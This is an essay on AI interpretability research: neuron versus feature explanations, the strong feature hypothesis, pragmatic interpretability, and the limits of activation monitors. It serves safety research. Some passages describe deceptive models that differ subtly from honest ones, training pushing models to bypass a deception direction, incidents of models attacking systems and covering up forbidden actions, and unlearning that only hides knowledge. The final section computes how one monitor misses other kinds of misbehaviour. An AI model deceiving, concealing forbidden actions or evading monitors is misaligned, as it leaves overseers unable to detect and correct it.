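In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution for two unrelated inputs, adding "John" when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

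Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder first.

### Readable neurons and governing neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a behaviour could still depend on many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

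Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.1 to the score for "Paris", and the model answers "Paris" whenever the total exceeds 2.5. Each neuron has a readable meaning, such as France, capital cities or the Eiffel Tower. Together they add 4, so removing any one leaves 3.9, and a researcher has to remove 15 before the answer changes. No single neuron governs the answer, but the total does. If the 40 neurons add vectors with a common part, a projection onto that part would measure the total. Finding readable neurons therefore neither shows that a governing direction exists nor rules one out.

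A behaviour can also depend on a combination of neurons. The Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither neuron alone would reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, so a list of what each neuron does would not cover what they can do together. However, the model can act on a combination only if some later component responds to it, and researchers can look for that component. Cammarata uses a similar test when he dismisses the original evidence for superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. He found nothing later in the network that responded to the combination.

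Most neuron activations seem to matter little. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of them each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But the remaining 7.8% is still a lot of neurons. If GPT-2 XL needed the same share, it would use about 24,000 neurons on each token.

Cammarata doesn't expect to find a single neuron for the behaviours that worry safety researchers. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he calls "deception" a useful starting point but thinks the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will have to discover. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours could mean.

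### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who works on the same Google DeepMind team as Nanda, has argued since 2024 that much interpretability work relies on an assumption few people state openly, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network does all its computing with directions, each of which stands for a concept that a person could understand by itself. If this were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the model, and a developer could check the model's safety by going through the list. Smith accepts that there is good evidence for a weaker version, that networks represent some things as directions.

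Smith's main argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose move A over move B because it searched 200 moves ahead and A led to better positions on average. The program must record its choice somewhere, but no single part of it has to record the reason. Similarly, an animal can effectively pursue the goal of having offspring through many separate habits, even though nothing inside it represents that goal.

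He adds that representations can't explain everything. If a chess player finds legal moves by consulting a picture of the board in her head, something still has to find the legal moves on that picture, which is the same problem again. At some point a mechanism must do the job without looking up a rule.

A list of features can also grow without adding any understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with ten features for colour and ten for shape. A sparse autoencoder with enough capacity may instead learn 100 features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". In the extreme case, it could learn one feature for every training example. Some useful quantities may also have no everyday meaning. For example, a program that repeats a step a fixed number of times keeps a count, which makes sense only to someone who already knows what the program is doing.

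These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could fail, but not how often it does. Smith calls AlphaZero's search a clear proof that knowledge of this kind is possible, but that search is a program that runs around the network, and he would be surprised to find one like it inside a language model's weights. He has since written that he was too cautious and should have called the hypothesis wrong. The 2026 findings about neurons make some directions easier to read, but they don't refute his argument, because a group of readable neurons could carry out a search without any of them representing the reasons for the result.

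Smith and a co-author have applied this reasoning to deception. They object to the assumption that every state worth monitoring has something like the refusal direction. A deceptive model must differ from an honest one somewhere in its network, but the difference needn't be a single simple feature. Even if many states do correspond to simple features, the ones that matter for safety may not. And if all of them do, researchers may not find those features before models become capable of dangerous deception.

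Deception may be harder than refusal to trace to a single direction, because refusals look alike and are easy to collect and average, while a successful lie looks like an honest answer. Someone replying to Smith hoped that a single deception direction might exist and give researchers time, but expected it to stop working on more advanced systems, probably because training would push models to bypass it.

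### Short explanations of large models

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary on the website AI Frontiers, argues against the wider project of explaining networks from their parts. It points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

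This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour, since that explanation needn't describe the rest of the model. "The model refuses when its projection passes a threshold" is short only because it leaves out how the model's billions of weights compute the projection. Smith similarly argues that saying a network recognises Arabic text with an Arabic feature doesn't explain whether the feature responds to the alphabet or the grammar.

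The commentary's more damaging point is that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases where no simple rule works. A short explanation will tend to leave these cases out, and they are often where the danger lies. AI Frontiers cites DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task, but these neurons explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly.

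The AI Frontiers commentary nevertheless recommends working with patterns of activity across many neurons, called directions, including changing a model's honesty or values along them. Its objection also applies to directions, because a direction usually comes from averages over chosen examples, and an average leaves out unusual cases.

### Judging a feature by its usefulness

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by asking only whether a feature helps with a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved over the previous year from reverse-engineering networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team works on problems that matter directly for safe advanced AI and that it is best placed to solve, and it measures its progress by experiment. Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable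 tasks that stand in for a safety goal. A researcher keeps a feature only if it does better than simpler methods on the task.

Several methods have done worse than expected under this standard. AI Frontiers reports that sparse autoencoders were less accurate than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind gave work on them lower priority in March 2025. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes similar comparisons for neurons. Neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering. Neurons need no training or labelled examples, so they could be most useful for new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has collected examples of yet.

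Critics of this programme can object that it replaces understanding with usefulness. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* jokes that researchers gave up on finding one true technique, even if that technique was "actually understanding things". Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction shows why this could matter. If it raises scores on maths problems, it passes a test of usefulness whether it tracks reasoning or merely the presence of numbers. That is enough for a user who only wants better answers to those problems. But a developer who later uses the direction to check whether a model is reasoning about a legal question could be badly misled by a flaw the original test would not have detected.

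A defender could reply that seeking understanding hasn't protected researchers from such mistakes. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that could also fire on vaguely religious text, or text with no logical connection to religion. Comparison with a simple baseline tends to expose such errors sooner than reading examples does. The pragmatic test seems right to me for choosing a tool for a known task, but the objection is right about any use beyond that task.

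Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. It now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with work that describes a model's thinking at different levels of detail. One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances contributed. Answering these questions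 doesn't require a single governing feature, and assuming one exists could end an investigation too early.

### What one monitor misses

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on monitors that read activations, and a monitor built from one kind of misbehaviour may miss other kinds. Suppose a monitor built from cases of kind A catches 95% of kind A cases and 20% of kind B cases. The table tracks 1,000 cases of misbehaviour under two mixes of A and B.

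| | 90% A, 10% B | 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A caught | 855 of 900 | 475 of 500 |
| Kind B caught | 20 of 100 | 100 of 500 |
| Total caught | 875 (87.5%) | 575 (57.5%) |
| Missed | 125 | 425 |

The monitor is no worse at catching either kind of misbehaviour, but its overall catch rate falls by 30 points and it misses more than three times as many cases. A developer who watches only the number of alarms would see about a third fewer and might conclude that the model was behaving better, even though the amount of misbehaviour hasn't changed.

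Using the monitor can change the mix. Suppose the developer starts with the 90:10 mix and retrains the model until the cases the monitor caught no longer occur. That leaves 45 cases of kind A and 80 of kind B. If later misbehaviour comes in these proportions, the monitor will catch only 47% of it.

The mix also affects how likely misbehaviour is when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose 10% of conversations involve misbehaviour and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. Without an alarm, the chance of misbehaviour falls to 1.4% under the 90:10 mix but only to 4.6% under the 50:50 mix. The developer can't tell which figure applies without knowing how common kind B is, and the monitor is bad at finding kind B. Smith makes a related distinction between using features to find examples of worrying behaviour and using them to guarantee that there is none. An alarm gives the developer something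 to investigate even if the feature is only one cause among several, but treating the absence of alarms as a guarantee requires evidence that the feature is present in every kind of case.

If a second monitor raised the catch rate for kind B to 80%, the overall rate would be 93.5% under the first mix and 87.5% under the second. False alarms would also increase, to as much as 2% of ordinary conversations if each monitor wrongly flags 1%. A second monitor also only works if somebody has already noticed kind B, so developers need to search for new kinds of misbehaviour using methods that don't depend on the existing monitor.

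Mistaking a control for the cause can also lead to the wrong repair. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, on models that other researchers had already treated. Developers check whether unlearning worked with a benchmark of questions about cyberattacks, where a lower score counts as success. But most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. On a test with four options per question, a model that has lost the facts and a model that fails to use them would both score about 25%, but someone who found a way around the block could still get the facts from the second model.
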